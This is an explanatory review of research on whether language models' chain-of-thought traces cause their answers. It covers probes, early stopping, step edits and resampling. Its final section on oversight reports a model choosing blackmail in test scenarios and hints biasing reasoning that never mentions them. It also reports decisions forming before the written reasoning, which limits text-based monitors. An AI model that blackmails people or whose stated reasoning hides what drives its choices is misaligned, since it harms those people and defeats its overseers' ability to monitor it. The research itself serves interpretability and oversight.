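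Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to end the thinking early. According to their abstract, this cut tokens by up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. At other thresholds, described in the main text, it cut tokens by 68 and 50 percent and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. At that level, a model that normally gets 90 percent of questions right would make 12.7 errors per 100 questions instead of 10. The probe, not the model, supplies the answer, so some of the added errors may be the probe's misreadings, but others are probably mistakes that the model would have corrected.

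### Does an early answer make the rest unnecessary?

A check can be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model reaches an answer in each of 100 traces, five of them wrong, and further checking corrects three. Cutting the traces off before the check would give the same answer in 97 cases, but would leave five errors instead of two. The benefit in practice is modest. Kang and colleagues found that the reasoning after the first proposed answer raised accuracy slightly and used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens, depending on the test set.

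The early reading may also be weaker evidence than it seems. A probe can find information that the model isn't using, or combine clues that the model hasn't yet combined. Boppana and colleagues trained a second probe on random labels, and its accuracy was close to chance. This makes it unlikely that the main probe had just memorized its training data, but it doesn't show that the model had already combined the clues. Forced answers partly avoid this problem because the model produces the answer itself. But a forced answer may still be a guess, and on an easy question a first guess will often match the final choice.

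The probe may also be detecting an answer that the model is about to mention, a problem Han, Kim and Jeon raise in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. On a synthetic reasoning task, just before a small Qwen model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97 percent of the time. At the same point, another probe identified the final answer only 22 percent of the time, barely above chance.

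On MMLU, the result was the opposite. Han and colleagues used the same type of probe as *Reasoning Theater* and found that it could read Qwen3-8B's final answer much more easily than the next option the model would mention. The probe beat a simple baseline by 40 points even before the model had referred to any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer rather than the right one. An upcoming mention therefore can't explain most early readings on MMLU, at least for this model.

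Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models use this early information. They trained probes on the internal activity of five small chat models, just before the models began to reason about yes-or-no questions, to predict the final answer. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity in the direction the probe had found. This changed the answer more often than pushes of equal strength in unrelated directions, so the information can affect the answer. Sometimes the model invented facts to fit its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

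But an answer can change even when it is readable from the start. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model, yet more than half of the answers flipped when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version. Their results may not carry over to reasoning models, since pushing the internal activity of the one reasoning model they tested rarely changed its answer.

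### Altering the later steps

A more direct test is to change the text after the answer has settled and see whether the answer changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most, which they call the commitment boundary. It came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b. They excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so easy questions alone can't explain the early boundaries.

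Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by up to 5 and forced an answer. When they changed a fifth of the numbers, the model kept its original answer in 95 percent of runs if the changes came after the boundary, and in 61 percent if they came before it. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 72 and 27 percent of runs, respectively. They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence on the answer.

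The comparison is uneven, though, because when the later text was changed, the model could still read the intact earlier text, which was enough to produce the answer. Changing the earlier text also removed everything after it, so no later check could correct the error. The model was not ignoring the later text either, since more than a quarter of the answers changed when half of the numbers in it were changed.

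Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step both with the earlier text intact and with altered numbers in it. Let p be the probability that the model, when forced, gives the answer it gives after the full trace. The first subscript is 1 if the earlier text is intact and 0 if it is altered, and the second does the same for the step itself. The score is

$$\text{TTS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(|p_{11}-p_{10}| + |p_{01}-p_{00}|\right)$$

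Suppose the counting example had ended after the fourth step, a check that confirms 60. If the earlier steps are intact, the probability of 60 might be 0.98 with the original check and 0.96 with an altered one. If the earlier steps contain errors, the two probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.10. The score is then ½ × (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26, and nearly all of it comes from the case with errors. A truncation test would class the check as useless because the answer was already 60 before it.

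Even by this broader measure, many steps had almost no effect. On MATH, about 35 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60 percent of those from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. But steps with and without much effect alternated throughout the traces, and later steps scored higher on average. One likely reason is that later steps more often state the answer, which the model can copy when it is forced to answer. Some of the checks had an effect and others had none, so a reader can't tell from a check's wording whether it affected the answer.

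In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the text of steps during which an internal signal of the answer barely changed. Accuracy shifted by only 0.2 points. This suggests that much of the text was unnecessary, although an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. The researchers call such steps "confabulated" but acknowledge that the steps may do something the signal does not capture.

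Tests that alter or remove one step at a time can miss reasoning that the model uses. If a trace reaches the answer by two separate methods, removing either leaves the other, so neither seems to matter. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that a model with several sufficient lines of reasoning can look as if it uses none of them.

### Resampling instead of editing

Researchers can also let the model write an alternative to a step and continue from there. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's first estimate is 20. But the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19.

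At sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that end in the right answer rises sharply. Forced answers don't show this rise because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. Later, the model notices that 19 conflicts with its earlier 20, rechecks the conversion and finds the leading zero. Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model from attending to individual sentences and found that these checks drew on the earlier steps. It is less clear whether such checks protect the answer, because the main analysis leaves out sentences written after more than 98 percent of continuations agree.

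The experiment with false corrections, described earlier, is a better test of late checking. Researchers inserted a false correction after the model had reached the right answer, and models that could keep thinking nearly always recovered. Later reasoning can therefore repair an error, even if most traces contain none.

Resampling also suggests that editing traces by hand underestimates the effect of reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into a model's trace in scenarios where it could blackmail someone. Sentences written by people or copied from other traces hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. Models often ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit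 the trace, so studies that change numbers or replace steps may also underestimate how much those steps matter.

### Reading traces to oversee a model

A trace can influence the answer even when it omits the reason for that answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the same model increasingly long portions of these traces, but not the hint. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The hint had biased many small steps in the reasoning, with no single sentence revealing its influence.

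A model's stated reasons may also have little effect on its choice. In the blackmail scenarios, some traces contained sentences about the model's own survival. Removing that idea from the whole trace hardly changed the outcome, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail changed it more.

An AI agent's decision may come before its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool, before it had written any reasoning. Changing that activity reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. A monitor that relies on the text to detect a decision may therefore react late. Boppana and colleagues suggest monitoring internal activity as well, though a probe used for this should pass the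 kind of test that Han and colleagues propose.

Studies disagree about when a trace is most informative. *Reasoning Theater* suggests that traces are most informative on hard questions, where the model needs the text to reach an answer. Li and colleagues found that the internal signal and the written answer tended to agree less on tasks where reasoning helped more. But their measure also counts a mismatch when the right answer appears in the text before it shows up in the internal signal, as can happen when a model lists the options. Low agreement therefore doesn't always mean that the model had reached its answer early.

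For an important decision, a reader can learn more by resampling the trace from several points than by studying a single trace closely. If the decision stays the same when a stated reason no longer appears in the trace, that reason probably didn't drive it. Resampling this way works only with models that let a user resume a partial trace.
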